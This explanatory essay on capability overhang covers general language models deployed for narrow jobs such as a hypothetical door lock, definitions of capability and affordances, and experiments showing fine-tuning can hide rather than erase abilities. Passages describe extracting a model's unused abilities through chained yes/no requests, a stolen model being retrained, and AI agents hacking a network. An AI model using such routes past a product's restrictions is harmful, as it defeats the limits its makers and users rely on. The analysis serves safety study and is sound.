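# Capability overhang in narrow AI: when a system built for simple tasks could do far more

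## What a capability overhang is, and why simple products contain general models

A capability overhang is the gap between what people use an AI system for and what its underlying model, the trained network inside it, could do. For most of AI's history the gap was small, because engineers trained each network for one job and it could do little else. In recent years, many makers have instead taken a large general-purpose model and given it one modest job inside a product. This is usually a language model, a network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next.

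Suppose an engineer connects such a model to the electric lock on the front door of an apartment building. The model receives a visitor's spoken or typed request to enter, along with a list of residents and some rules about deliveries, and returns either "open" or "stay shut". A few lines of ordinary code then release the bolt or leave it locked. Given a different question, the same model could compute an orbital transfer, including the strength of the two engine burns that move a satellite from a low orbit to a higher one and the time between them. The lock doesn't need this ability, but the model has it because its training text included physics problems as well as everything that helps it interpret a courier's message.

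The door is a hypothetical example, but similar products exist. TechCrunch's *A satellite just learned to find things on its own* describes a demonstration in which a satellite ran Gemma 3, a Google DeepMind model that takes in both pictures and text. Researchers gave it requests in plain English. One, quoted in Gadget Review's *A Satellite Just Learned to Search Its Own Imagery in Real Time*, was to "identify infrastructure around railway hubs". The satellite sorted its images, flagged areas of interest and sent down its findings instead of the raw images. Google designed Gemma 3 to run on limited hardware far from a data center, but a small model can still be general, and the demonstration used this one for the narrow task of sorting images.

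### Narrow by construction and narrow by deployment

A thermostat has no such gap, because all it can do is compare a temperature with a setting and switch the heating on or off.

Much more sophisticated systems are nearly as confined. In *Import AI 310*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Jack Clark (2022), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes two. One is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess player, which learned the game without seeing any human games and still arrived at concepts much like those of human players (the value of the pieces first, then a burst of opening knowledge). It plays chess superbly but cannot read a sentence. The other is BCOOLER, a controller that recommends settings for the cooling plant in two commercial buildings and cut the energy they used for cooling by between 9% and 13%. BCOOLER surprised its makers a little by learning to correct for badly calibrated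 sensors, but this was still part of controlling the cooling. Even within cooling, DeepMind listed as future work the problem of moving the controller to other buildings without extensive engineering for each one.

Image classifiers belong in the same group. AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, takes a photograph and returns one of a thousand labels. Willison (2026) quotes the writer Robin Sloan, who places AlexNet in a line of famous systems, from the Perceptron to AlphaFold, that were each trained for a particular purpose. Sloan adds that language models were also trained for a purpose but turned out to be general. Sloan also claims that artificial general intelligence has already arrived, but the observation about the older systems doesn't depend on that claim and is hard to dispute.

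Systems like these are *narrow by construction*, because their makers trained the model for one task and it can do little else. The door lock is *narrow by deployment*, because somebody has put a general model to one task. The two kinds look alike from the outside, since a lock that compares a keypad code with a stored number and a lock that runs a language model both open the door for the right visitor.

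*The Two Boundaries* (2026), a paper on AI governance, distinguishes the effects a system can produce, which depend on how it was built, from the effects that anyone oversees, which depend on policy. It uses the term "ungoverned capability" for effects that a system can produce but nobody oversees. A thermostat has almost none. How much the door lock has depends on what its model is connected to. If the model is connected only to a bolt, an orbital calculation has no effect, because the code discards any answer except the two it expects. Connecting the same model to a loudspeaker or the internet expands the set of possible effects without changing the model itself. The paper also describes the opposite mistake, "governance theater", which means making rules against things the system cannot do, such as putting an offensive-language filter on a thermostat.

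Some systems fall between the two kinds. CICERO, which Facebook built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, contains a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The model was trained first on general internet text and then, as Clark reports, on more than 40,000 games that people had played online. This second stage specialized a general model for one game. We can't infer from the label "Diplomacy player" how much of the general model remains, so finding out requires experiments.

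### Inside the product

The underlying model is, in practical terms, a large file of numbers. Once training has set them, the model takes in text or pictures and produces text. It does nothing else by itself, and it doesn't include a lock or a list of residents.

The system, or product, is the model together with its instructions, its inputs and outputs, any tools it can call and any filters that block particular requests or answers. In the door's case, the parts around the model are the microphone, the residents' list, the bolt and the code that connects them. Two products can share a model and have nothing else in common, so a product's name is a poor guide to what it contains.

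Makers have two main ways to point a general model at one job. The cheaper is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a developer gives the model before any user's request. For the door, the prompt might explain that the model controls an entrance, list who lives there and the hours for deliveries, and tell the model to reply with one of two answers. The model processes the prompt and each visitor's words as one continuous text. The prompt doesn't change any of the numbers in the model's file, so deleting it leaves the general model exactly as it was.

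Fine-tuning does alter them. The maker collects a smaller set of examples, say several thousand requests at the door with the right answer to each, and continues the training on those. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 321*, gives a sense of the price. Researchers at Stanford took LLaMA, a model from Facebook, and fine-tuned it on demonstrations that they had generated with one of OpenAI's models. The demonstrations cost about $500 and the fine-tuning about $100. In a blind comparison the result, Alpaca, won 90 times and the OpenAI model 89. (The Stanford group wanted a model that follows instructions of all kinds, so Alpaca came out general; a lock maker would use the same technique with duller examples.)

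### Why makers choose general models

Simple products contain general models partly because those models already exist and somebody else has paid for them. OpenAI kept the file for GPT-4 private but let outside developers use the model through an API, a connection over which their software sends requests and gets results back. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) describes the company's API as something for developers to build applications on. Similarly, the art website DeviantArt built its image generator, DreamUp, on an existing model called Stable Diffusion. A company that makes locks can therefore use a general model in its products without knowing how to train one.

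Adapting the model is also cheap. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a step towards "task-agnostic" AI, but considered the methods then available for steering it to a specific task extremely limited. Adapting a model to a new task had usually meant training it further on labelled examples. With GPT-3, a developer could describe the task in the prompt, add a few examples and often get usable results. When a tenant moves out, someone only has to edit a line of the prompt. Alpaca cost $600, while Adept, a startup training its own large models, had just raised $350 million when Clark wrote about both in the same issue. The sums are not directly comparable, since Adept's money also had to pay for staff and a product launch, but any lock maker would rather spend an amount close to the first.

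The deepest reason is probably language itself. People at a door do not speak in commands. A visitor might say that he has come about the boiler, that the lady in number 12 is expecting him, and that she may have told the office Thursday. To handle this properly, a system has to connect boilers with repair visits, the lady with a name on the list, and Thursday with today's date, possibly in Portuguese. Nobody can write down in advance all the sentences that visitors will use. A model that can handle them must have learned a great deal about the world, and there is no obvious way to limit its learning to what the job requires. Similarly, on the satellite, Gemma 3 needed only a new sentence to look for a new kind of target, whereas a classifier with fixed labels would have needed new training.

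Running a general model takes money and power, which favors smaller models in simple products. Boeing describes a prototype for use aboard spacecraft in which a lightweight open model, tuned for low power, writes plain-language summaries and alerts for operators and leaves most of the processing capacity for the mission. Smaller models like this one presumably have smaller overhangs. They also make cheap products possible. Hackaday's *What Will An LLM Be Good For In The Plateau Of Productivity?* says that the latest Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, can just about run a talking chatbot. It predicts that within a few years a chip costing a few dollars will do the same, and that the most unlikely household appliances will hold conversations. This is only a columnist's forecast, but the costs it relies on have been falling for decades.

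### The comparison with general-purpose chips

Electronics went through a similar change. *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, an online essay, describes how early video games each had their own logic circuits. General-purpose chips later replaced these, even in games as simple as Breakout that didn't need them. A microwave oven today uses a chip that can run any program, rather than a custom circuit, and has one program installed that counts down the minutes. An electric toothbrush has the same two-layer design of chip and program as the computer that guided the Apollo lander. Toothbrush makers used a general-purpose chip because it was cheap and standard, even though a toothbrush needs little of what the chip can do.

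The essay also predicts that AI will converge on systems that can pursue any goal. That is a much bigger claim, and the history of the microwave is not enough to show whether it is true.

The historical comparison with a microwave's chip is imperfect. The chip could compute an orbit only after somebody wrote a program and loaded it, which nobody can do from the keypad. A language model already has its abilities when it is built into a product, and the text it receives determines which ones it uses. Some of that text comes from whoever is using the product.

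A computer engineer who commented on the essay raised another objection. The engineer argued that general-purpose chips won because logic gates are cheap and extremely reliable, so a device that does a lot of unnecessary computing will still do its job. If gates failed often, engineers would use as few of them as possible. The engineer said current AI does fail often, so competent engineers will either keep it away from anything with "control authority" (the power to take actions that have consequences) or first distill it into a smaller model and restrict its inputs. The engineer had looked at the design of a water heater whose designer did not trust even the microcontroller and had added a fuse that cuts the power if the heating element stays on. The essay's author replied that a heater with a dedicated circuit would have had the fuse too, and that general and specialized chips are reliable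 because of the same components. He expected general AI to be at least as reliable as narrow AI.

The reply works for water heaters. It is much less convincing for language models, which have no component that anyone can trust the way an engineer trusts a logic gate. OpenAI (2023) conceded in its technical report that GPT-4 was "not fully reliable", and while models have improved enormously since then, *CAPE* (2025) could still complain that AI systems fail at doing exactly what they are supposed to do and that prompts are "suggestive rather than binding". (*CAPE* is promoting a remedy of its own, so some discount is in order. It also reserves the word "capability" for the reliable satisfaction of explicit requirements, which is close to the reverse of the usage here.)

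So the engineer has a good argument against putting a language model in charge of a lock, but the overhang can exist anyway. A model might misjudge one visitor in fifty, which is far too often for a front door, and still get the orbital transfer right most of the time. If anything, the two problems make each other worse, because a prompt that the model follows only loosely also does little to stop visitors from using its other capabilities.

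### Where the term comes from

The older phrase "hardware overhang" refers to unused computers rather than unused abilities. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) applies it to the case where the software for powerful AI arrives after the world has already built enough computers to run many copies of it.

By November 2022, Clark was writing about a "Capability Overhang problem". He was discussing the researcher Jason Wei's list of 137 abilities, including arithmetic and unscrambling words, that large language models have and small ones lack. Clark pointed out that people knew about these abilities only because somebody had built a test for each, and he asked about all the abilities nobody had thought to test for. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI announced GPT-4, he wrote that it, like GPT-3 before it, "has a capability overhang", because neither OpenAI nor its partners had any idea of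 the true extent of what it could do. He expected users to find out collectively over the following years, and he concluded that nobody knew the full range of possible misuse either.

Clark therefore used "capability overhang" to mean a model's unknown abilities, and the term is still used this way. *Import AI 438* (Clark, 2025) discusses a test in which ten human professionals and several AI agents competed at hacking a real university network of about 8,000 machines. Some existing agents refused the task or found nothing, but ARTEMIS, software that organizes language models into a supervisor with as many helpers as the job needs, performed about as well as the professionals. Clark took the result as evidence that today's systems are "under-elicited", meaning that people haven't done enough to get the best performance the systems are capable of.

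The same issue opens with an essay on a different problem, which is that most people make little use of AI abilities that are already known. Clark describes building a detailed simulation of predators and prey with an AI coding tool in a few hours, and contrasts this with most people, who ask a chatbot how to roast a turkey. OpenAI has since adopted the term "capability overhang" for this shallow use. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them, and estimates it partly from the sevenfold difference in computing effort between heavy and typical users. In *AI for self empowerment*, the company defines it slightly differently, as the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from it. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, made the same case in a piece that Fortune (2026) covered.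 OpenAI sells access to these tools, and its proposed solution is for everyone to use them more.

From here on, "capability overhang" means the abilities that came with a model and that the product does not need, whether or not anyone has discovered them. Neither of the other usages fits the door lock. Its maker may already know that the model can handle orbital mechanics, so the ability need not be unknown. People at the door already get full value from the product, because they only want to come in. More use would close the gap that worries OpenAI, but a building manager would rather be sure that the lock's spare abilities stay idle.

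The word "could" in the definition is still imprecise. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". It is not obvious what trying would mean for a model that can only move a bolt.

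## What it means to say that a system could do more

The lock on the apartment building has never computed an orbital transfer and, as installed, never will. Saying that it could means that it would under different conditions, such as if someone asked it a different question, gave it a way to output more than the movement of a bolt, or perhaps trained it further. Researchers have described these conditions in several ways, and the size of a capability overhang depends on which description one uses.

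### Capability as a match between two functions

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, call the usual informal treatment of capabilities insufficient for safety work and propose three ways to tighten it. The most mathematical treats the model as a function f, which turns inputs into outputs, and the capability as another function g, which gives the right output every time. The model has capability g over a set of inputs A when

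f|A ≈ g

or in words, when f, restricted to the inputs in A, gives roughly the same outputs as g. Their example is addition. If A contains only whole numbers, the statement is that the model can add whole numbers, and it implies nothing about fractions.

For the orbital question, g takes the heights of two circular orbits and returns the change in speed that a spacecraft needs to get from one to the other. A could be every pair of heights up to 36,000 km. Nobody can test every pair, so a tester tries a sample and needs a further argument to cover the rest, for instance that the model's answers vary smoothly. Unlike an ordinary test score, this definition makes A explicit, so people can agree that a model that handles low orbits but fails on high ones has the capability over a smaller set.

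The definition also separates the lock from its model. With p for the system prompt, x for the visitor's words and c for the code that works the bolt, the deployed lock is

F(x) = c(f(p + x))

The lock F has two possible outputs, while g, to three figures, has about a thousand. The model f may have the capability to compute g, but however good f is, F cannot match g on any set of orbits with more than two different answers, at least in a single request.

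Anwar and colleagues' other two proposals define a capability by something that underlies a model's outputs. The first identifies a capability with a computation inside the network, such as a group of connected units that performs addition, whether or not those units are ever active. This would suit the study of overhangs well, because machinery for orbital mechanics would count even in a lock that never used it, but the methods for finding such machinery still have serious technical problems. The second is adapted from the psychology of intelligence testing. Researchers give many models many questions and extract a few underlying factors that account for most of the differences in their scores. A lock maker might then estimate a model's orbital skill from its results in physics and arithmetic, but the factors may not correspond to anything people would recognize as a skill. For decisions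 about products, people can currently use only the definition by inputs and outputs.

### How often the model has to succeed

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. The sign "≈" therefore depends on an unstated choice about how often the answer must be right.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses "accuracy" for the chance of success on one attempt and "capability" for the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. If accuracy is p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a model solves an orbital transfer problem one time in fifty. Its accuracy is 2%, but its chance of getting at least one right answer in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

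The same paper counts a question as within a model's range once p passes a small threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%, so a model that succeeds one time in fifty counts as capable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a higher threshold. If a model fails 128 times out of 128, its true success rate is probably below 3/128, about 2.3%, and the paper treats anything under that figure as effectively impossible for the model. The one-in-fifty model, at 2%, would therefore count as incapable.

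Whether a model that succeeds only occasionally counts as able to do a task should depend on whether anyone can recognize a right answer. A hacker can use a model that succeeds 2% of the time, because each program either breaks in or doesn't, but an engineer with 100 different figures for an engine burn and no way to check them can't. It may help to report two numbers, as *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) does. The floor counts the tasks a model solves on every attempt, and the ceiling also includes those it solves only sometimes. In the paper's worked example, a model's floor falls from 90 to 0 while its ceiling stays at 90, so the model can still do everything it could do before, but none of it reliably. The floor is more useful for deciding whether to rely on an unused ability, and the ceiling for judging whether that ability is a danger.

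### What "trying" means for a lock

The account of capability in terms of trying comes from *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024). They start from what they take to be engineers' working assumption, that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some background conditions. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

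They think this is too broad, because a model can produce right answers by coincidence. A model told to output 57 whatever the question is will answer 23 + 34 correctly, but nobody would take that as evidence that it can add. So they say a model can do a task if, in some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. They call producing such output "trying", but they don't mean that the model has a will or makes an effort.

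Under the suggested test, a model that is trying to do a task should change its output when the tester changes something that matters to the task, but not when the tester changes something that doesn't. In the orbital transfer, raising the starting height from 300 to 400 km lowers the total change of speed from 3.89 to 3.85 km/s, so the model's answer should change too. Replacing "change of speed" with "delta-v", the engineers' term, should make no difference. A model that has only memorized a textbook's figure for 300 km would repeat it for 400 km and fail the test.

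This gives "trying" a workable meaning even when the model can only move a bolt. Suppose a tester tells the lock to open if the transfer to geostationary orbit (the high orbit where a satellite keeps pace with Earth's rotation) needs a velocity change of more than 2 km/s. The bolt should open for a transfer from an altitude of 300 km and stay shut for one from 20,000 km, which needs only about 0.8 km/s, however the tester phrases the question. One correct response could be a guess, but a long run of them, with thresholds close to the true values, would be hard to explain unless the model was doing the calculation.

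Harding and Sharadin also distinguish a generic ability from a deployment-specific one. They imagine a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output of a certain kind. The model keeps its generic ability to produce that output, but the system of model and filter can't produce it. The standard comparison in philosophy is a vase in thick bubble wrap. A person who can ordinarily break a vase keeps that general ability but can't break this one. In the lock example, the bolt plays the same role as the bubble wrap. A maker can also restrict the inputs. Some customer-service products offer a fixed menu of requests and turn the customer's choice into a hidden prompt, so the customer's own words never reach the model.

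Harding and Sharadin acknowledge a problem with their account. Suppose training has made a model never attempt a certain task, under any prompt. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it has lost the ability. As a possible fix, they suggest requiring that some action leading to success be practically available, meaning that the model has a reasonable probability of producing it. Only experiments on fine-tuning can show whether real training ever removes an ability so thoroughly.

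### Affordances

Neither definition has a good term for the things around a model that it can use, such as an output channel, a tool, a network connection or time to compute. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues call these affordances in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a 2024 paper from the AI safety organization Apollo Research. They use the term to sort capabilities into nested sets.

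A system's *contextual* capabilities are what it could do now with the affordances it has. Its *reachable* capabilities also include whatever it could do after using those affordances to get more. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which might be unable to add two six-digit numbers but could find and use an online calculator if it had a web browser. A system's *absolute* capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical affordances. A chatbot whose file sits in cold storage has the absolute capability to converse, but it has no contextual or reachable capabilities until somebody loads it.

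The lock's contextual capabilities are limited to sorting visitors. Its reachable capabilities are about the same, because controlling a bolt gives the model almost no way to acquire anything else. Its absolute capabilities include orbital mechanics.

The phrase "any hypothetical affordances" is very broad, however. It would include a telephone line to an astronomer who is willing to do the calculations, so a model that knows no physics would count as absolutely capable of orbital mechanics as long as it could ask for help. To measure what a system could do, evaluators have to specify which affordances are available to it.

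Saying that a system could do more also requires defining what counts as part of it. Sharkey and colleagues include the prompt and any attached database, because these can change what the system can do. A model with no skill at attacking computers might gain some from a prompt that contains the manual for an attack program. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the bare trained network and count everything else as background, a choice they describe as largely a convention. Their convention is more useful for a product built on a shared model, because the bare network is what the lock has in common with a chatbot.

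### The overhang as a difference between two sets

These pieces are enough for a definition. Let T(affordances, effort) be the set of tasks that the underlying model does reliably when it has the stated affordances and somebody has put the stated effort into elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its best performance. Let D be the set of tasks that the deployed system can do as it stands. Then

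overhang(affordances, effort) = T(affordances, effort) − D

Subtracting D from T removes every task that is also in D. This works well when the product does only its job. If visitors can already get the lock to do some unrelated task, that task is in D, so the subtraction removes it even though the job doesn't require it. In that case, one should subtract only the tasks the job requires.

The size of the overhang depends on which changes to the system are allowed. If none are, T contains only what the deployed system already does, and the overhang is empty. Each further affordance or hour of elicitation can add tasks to T but needn't remove any, because the tester is free to ignore it. With unlimited tools and retraining, T might contain nearly everything. A claim that a product "has a large overhang" is therefore incomplete without a list of the allowed changes.

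Anyone who claims that a system could do more must also say what counts as doing the task. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026) gave language models a problem from an international competition in trajectory design. The task was to plan how a fleet of ships would mine asteroids over 15 years, choosing from 60,000 candidates. The models' written strategies were often good. On a list of 26 points drawn up by experienced competitors, the average score rose from 9.30 for GPT-4-Turbo to 21.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another language model did the marking, however, and markers disagreed widely. GPT-5 gave its own plans 10.75 on average, while Gemini 3 Pro gave the same plans 19.75. No attempt produced a trajectory that the competition's checking program would accept. The worst and most common fault was mixed units, such as kilometers in one place and meters in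 another. Another persistent fault was a blank line at the end of the file, which crashed the checker.

Several of these models could do the task if it is to devise a sensible mining strategy, but none could if it is to submit a valid solution. One obstacle is only a blank line, which a person could fix within an hour, so allowing a little more effort might make a large difference to T. Fixing the units would take longer, and even then nobody knows whether the trajectories would work.

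### The door's orbital calculation

The calculation in question is short. A Hohmann transfer is the cheapest two-burn route between two circular orbits in the same plane. The spacecraft fires its engine to stretch its circle into an ellipse that just touches the higher orbit, coasts halfway around, and fires again to turn the ellipse into the larger circle. At a distance r from the center of the Earth, its speed is

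v = √(μ(2/r − 1/a))

where μ is 398,600 km³/s², a constant for the Earth's gravity, and a is half the long axis of the orbit. On a circle, a equals r, and the formula shrinks to v = √(μ/r).

The Earth's radius is 6,378 km, so an orbit 300 km up has r = 6,678 km. A geostationary orbit has r = 42,164 km. For the ellipse that joins them, a is the average of the two, 24,421 km. Putting these into the formula gives four speeds, in km/s:

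| Burn | Speed before | Speed after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 300 km | 7.726 | 10.152 | 2.43 |
| At geostationary height | 1.608 | 3.075 | 1.47 |

The total is 3.89, or roughly 3.9 km/s. The coast between burns lasts half the period of the ellipse, π√(a³/μ), which comes to about 19,000 seconds or five and a quarter hours. (Most real launches also have to tilt the orbit, which costs extra.)

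A student could do this with a calculator and the formula, and a current large model very likely could too. *APBench and benchmarking large language model performance in fundamental astrodynamics problems* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of basic questions about orbits for testing language models. A rather small model may be enough for many of them. *Taramandal-GPT* (Sharma, Gupta and Abidi, 2026) describes a system based on Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, and reports results competitive with those of leading models on the collection's 299 questions. The system could also look things up in reference documents, so its results aren't due to the model alone.

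### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose the lock's model can do the calculation and will do it for anyone who asks. Whether its instructions would stop it is a separate question. In what follows, the model's file stays the same and only its surroundings change.

If the model controls only the door's bolt, it can send one bit per request, open or shut. A three-digit answer between 0.00 and 9.99 is one of 1,000 possibilities, so conveying it takes about ten bits (log₂ 1000 ≈ 10), more than the bolt can send in one request.

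A visitor can still find the total, though slowly, by halving the range with each request. The visitor asks the lock to open if the total is at least 5.00 km/s (it stays shut), then at least 2.50 (it opens), then at least 3.75 (it opens). Ten requests narrow a thousand possibilities to one. If the model gets each comparison right 95% of the time, all ten come out right only about 60% of the time, so the visitor would have to repeat some requests. If the maker allowed each visitor only three requests, the visitor would get three bits and could learn only that the total is between 3.75 and 5.00 km/s. The number of requests allowed is therefore also an affordance, although it is not part of the model.

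If the bolt is replaced with a small screen that shows whatever text the model produces, the visitor gets all ten bits at once, along with the working. The visitor no longer needs a code or patience, and can ask for things that no practical series of yes-or-no questions would extract, such as a whole mission plan. Of all the changes to the lock, this one probably adds the most for its cost.

The next thing to vary is how much the model can write before it answers. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many current models work through a problem in text first. The working above would take a few hundred tokens. A maker who wants a quick, cheap lock might cap the output at five, which would leave almost no room for working. The model might still get the answer right for a 300 km orbit, because 3.9 km/s is a common textbook figure, but for a 437 km orbit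 it would more likely be guessing.

*OrbitTAMP* (Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of how much such a limit can matter. It tested GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, on commands for a spacecraft that approaches and inspects another. A typical command told the spacecraft to drift towards the target, stay close for one orbit and then withdraw, with fuel as the priority. In one version of the test, the model got only the command and the physical situation and had to propose times and positions by itself, within 3,000 tokens. In three sets of 100 commands, it ran out of tokens on 45, 44 and, in a set with terse radio-style wording, 69. Its blank replies counted as failures, though they reflect the limit as much as the model. With more tokens, some of them would presumably have become answers, though not necessarily good ones.

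The model could also do better without more tokens. In the full version of the system, it had only 900 tokens per call, but it received a list of standard maneuvers and a form to fill in, and other software chose the remaining details and computed the path. With leading models in that role, the system recovered exactly what the command had specified 98% of the time. Takubo and colleagues concluded that the unaided model's main weakness was in connecting commands to the way spacecraft operate. In the few cases where it understood the intent, its paths could be competitive in quality. Anyone who had tested only the unaided version, with its fixed token limit, would have greatly underestimated the model's ability at spacecraft planning.

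A calculator is a smaller addition. It computes the square roots, which a model that works in text may get wrong, but the model still has to choose which numbers to enter. Most of the credit therefore belongs to the model, because someone who knows no orbital mechanics would get nowhere with the same calculator. The model would deserve very little credit if the tool were a program with a button marked "Hohmann transfer". Anwar and colleagues treat the division of credit between a model and its tools as an unsolved problem, and suggest borrowing methods from game theory for dividing what a team has earned. The division often doesn't matter for safety, since a harmful result does the same damage whether the model or its calculator did the arithmetic.

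A network connection changes more than any other single addition, because it lets the model obtain further affordances. The model could look up a satellite's current orbit, which it can't learn from training on old text. It could also fetch trajectory software, rent a computer to run it on and send the results to anyone. Most of what a chatbot can do would move from the lock's absolute capabilities into its reachable ones, because the model would no longer be limited to moving the bolt.

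*AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what a general model can do when it has ample tools and time. The researchers tested five systems on 35 problems in planning satellite missions, giving them scientific software, a workspace for writing and running programs, a checking program and two hours per problem. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, produced a valid plan for all 35. On three of the seven types of problem, its average score beat the best results from specialized solvers. On stereo imaging, which requires satellites to photograph the same ground from different angles, it scored 68.91, well below the specialized solvers' best of 96.05. Kimi K2.6 also produced 35 valid plans, but it scored 0.25 on stereo imaging because many of its pictures did not combine into usable pairs.

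Wang and colleagues attribute these scores to the whole system, and they would count the same model with different tools as a different entry. That rule is sensible for ranking systems, but it means that no score in the table measures the capability of GPT-5.4 alone. The same model would not produce satellite plans if it were used to operate a bolt and had a five-token limit.

### If retraining can add anything

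Retraining is a different kind of change from adding tools or tokens, and with enough of it, almost any large network can learn to do almost anything. AlphaZero's network, enlarged where necessary and trained for long enough on a library of text, would also discuss orbital transfers. If "could" includes what a system could do after retraining, then every network has the same enormous overhang, there is no distinction between narrow by construction and narrow by deployment, and saying what a product could do "in principle" tells us nothing about the product.

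This is partly right, and Harding and Sharadin accept that fine-tuning an old model does not differ in kind from training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. They also say that fine-tuning produces a different model, so strictly speaking its abilities are not those of the original.

But systems can differ hugely in how much retraining they need, and that difference is informative. Harding and Sharadin point out that if a model learns a task with very little additional computing, compared for example with its original training, this is indirect evidence that it already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of computing needed could measure how hard an ability is to bring out. The door needs no retraining, because somebody can just delete the prompt, attach a screen and ask. AlphaZero would need something close to the full training of a language model, and its knowledge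 of chess would contribute almost nothing.

The choice of comparison needs some care. Suppose a maker fine-tunes the lock's model to open whenever a request contains the word "marmalade". This takes a trivial amount of computing next to the model's original training, but it would be silly to conclude that the model had a hidden talent for marmalade. The task is just easy, and a fresh network would pick it up quickly as well. A better measure is the ratio

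(cost of bringing this model to the task) ÷ (cost of bringing an untrained network to the same standard)

A ratio near zero means the ability was mostly there before, while a ratio near one means the new training supplied it. Marmalade takes little training whether the network starts out trained or untrained, so it no longer looks like a hidden ability. To answer free-form questions about orbits, an untrained network would first have to learn a language.

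Measuring only the added computing, however, leaves out what the prompt contributes. Anwar and colleagues describe a model that can add, and can also multiply when given a long prompt that explains and demonstrates multiplication. No retraining took place, so the ratio is zero, but much of the skill may have come from the prompt. They say there is no reliable way to tell whether a model already had an ability or learned it from the prompt. For the orbital transfer, a tester can at least ask the question with and without the speed formula. A model that succeeds only with the formula has shown that it can do arithmetic and follow instructions, but not that it knows orbital mechanics.

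The effort needed to get more out of a system varies, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. For a real product, the sensible cut-off depends on who might make the change. A visitor can only talk to the lock, and only while standing at the door. A tenant who has found the installer's password can rewrite the prompt. A thief who copies the model's file can fine-tune it and attach a screen, a calculator and a network connection. The overhang is small for the visitor, mostly because the lock can do little besides move its bolt, and large for the thief, who now has a general-purpose model.

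## Experiments on whether training for one task removes the others

The thief would get less from the stolen file if the maker had first removed the abilities that the lock doesn't need. Fine-tuning looks like a way to do this. After several thousand examples of visitors and verdicts, the model will answer "open" or "stay shut" to almost anything, including a question about satellites. This could be because the training erased what the model knew about orbital mechanics, or because it only taught the model not to show that knowledge.

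### The first experiments

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied whether fine-tuning removes earlier abilities, using networks simple enough that they could examine the internal workings. In their main experiment, they trained small language models on strings of letters from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting how often a given letter occurs. Most of the counting examples used the letter a. The researchers then fine-tuned each model to count only b's.

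In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than it had a's. A model could therefore get every answer right by counting the a's and adding one, without learning to count b's. Models with almost no earlier practice on b's (one counting task in a thousand) took this shortcut. Their accuracy at counting a's soon fell sharply, so an ordinary test would have suggested that they had forgotten how.

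Training the model to count b's had not removed its ability to count a's. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the values inside a network, could still read off the number of a's. When the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, the network's basic units, the model went back to counting a's and got worse at counting b's. Jain and colleagues call the small part added by training a "wrapper". The model still computed the number of a's, but the wrapper changed that result before the model gave its answer.

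The researchers also measured how quickly the old skill came back with practice. Models that had taken the shortcut needed about 3,000 training steps to count a's perfectly again, against 4,500 for a comparison model first trained to count b's. That is a smaller difference than readers might expect from the word "wrapper". Models with plenty of early practice on both letters needed only 100 to 1,000 steps.

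A second experiment used models that wrote short children's stories with requested features, such as a twist or a bad ending. The researchers fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. One method cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a control model trained without any twists. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model put a twist in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%, and after 300 steps the figures were 69% and 44%. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up. These percentages vary a lot between measurements (another model went from 88% at 30 steps to 50% at 300), so they probably come from few stories. But all six fine-tuned models wrote twists more often than the control at both 30 and 300 steps, although most had also done so before this training began.

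In the same year, Kotha and colleagues reached a related conclusion in *Understanding catastrophic forgetting in language models via implicit inference*. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills when a network trains on something new. They found that some of this loss was only apparent, because fine-tuned models could do a task again once someone rephrased it. Anyone who can prompt a model can try rephrasing, even without access to its weights.

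A model can also have an ability before its output shows it. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained toy image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones, which the generators had never seen. Early in training, the generators drew something close to one of the familiar kinds. Later, the request still failed, but the researchers could produce the right picture by adjusting values inside the network. With more training, the generators drew small blue circles when asked. Park and colleagues compare the middle stage to a bilingual person who normally speaks only one of their languages. They hypothesize that large models also acquire abilities before ordinary prompts reveal them, but an experiment on 32-pixel-wide pictures of circles can't show whether that is true.

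### Later results with larger models

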